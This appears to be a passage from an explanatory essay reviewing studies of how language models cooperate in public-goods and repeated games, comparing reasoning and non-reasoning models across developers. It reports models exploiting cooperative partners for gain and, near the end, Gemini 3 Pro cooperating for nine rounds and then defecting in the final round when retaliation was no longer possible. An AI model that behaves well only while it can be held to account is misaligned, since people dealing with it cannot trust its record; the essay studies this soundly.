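People with high scores cooperated more in long games at Warwick because cooperating earned them more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes language models more or less cooperative. In one game, each of four players either keeps some points or puts them in a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If each starts with 100 points and all contribute, each ends up with 200. A player who keeps her 100 while the other three contribute ends up with 250.

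Li and Shirado found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of single-round games, but in 33% when they had it work through fifteen steps of reasoning first. They then compared ordinary models with versions designed to reason at length before answering.

| Models | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
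| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 93% |

In a single round, a selfish player does best by keeping the points, so the reasoning models may simply have been better at working that out. That explanation works less well for repeated games. Over ten rounds, all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, while all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of them, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall. The clever students at Warwick, by contrast, learned to cooperate. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 may have treated each round as if it were the last.

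In later studies, cooperation doesn't decline steadily as models become more capable. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in repeated games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its smaller ones.

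The models differed much less in skills such as coordinating with a partner. This fits the orthogonality thesis on a small scale, since it implies that similar ability can go with very different behaviour, depending on training. But the support is weak, because two models could behave differently in a game without having different final goals.

Other recent work is less encouraging. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Contracts and neutral mediators were the most effective at getting them to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that were told to cooperate but failed to help others, even when helping had no downside for them. More capable models were sometimes worse, but tiny rewards for helping improved cooperation among models that had understood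 the task and still not cooperated.

Reasoning can also help a model cooperate when cooperation is in its own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player as well as for the group. Reasoning models cooperated almost every time, while models without reasoning did so less reliably. This preliminary result fits the idea that better reasoning helps an agent recognise its own interests, which sometimes coincide with other people's.

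All these rates depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in nearly every one of Li and Shirado's single-round games, but in Affonso's ten-round games it cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, including the first. A model's cooperation rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat people elsewhere.

Even a long record of cooperation can be misleading. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both seemed cooperative for the first nine rounds. Gemini cooperated in more than half of its choices in each of those rounds, but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have considered that the game was about to end.
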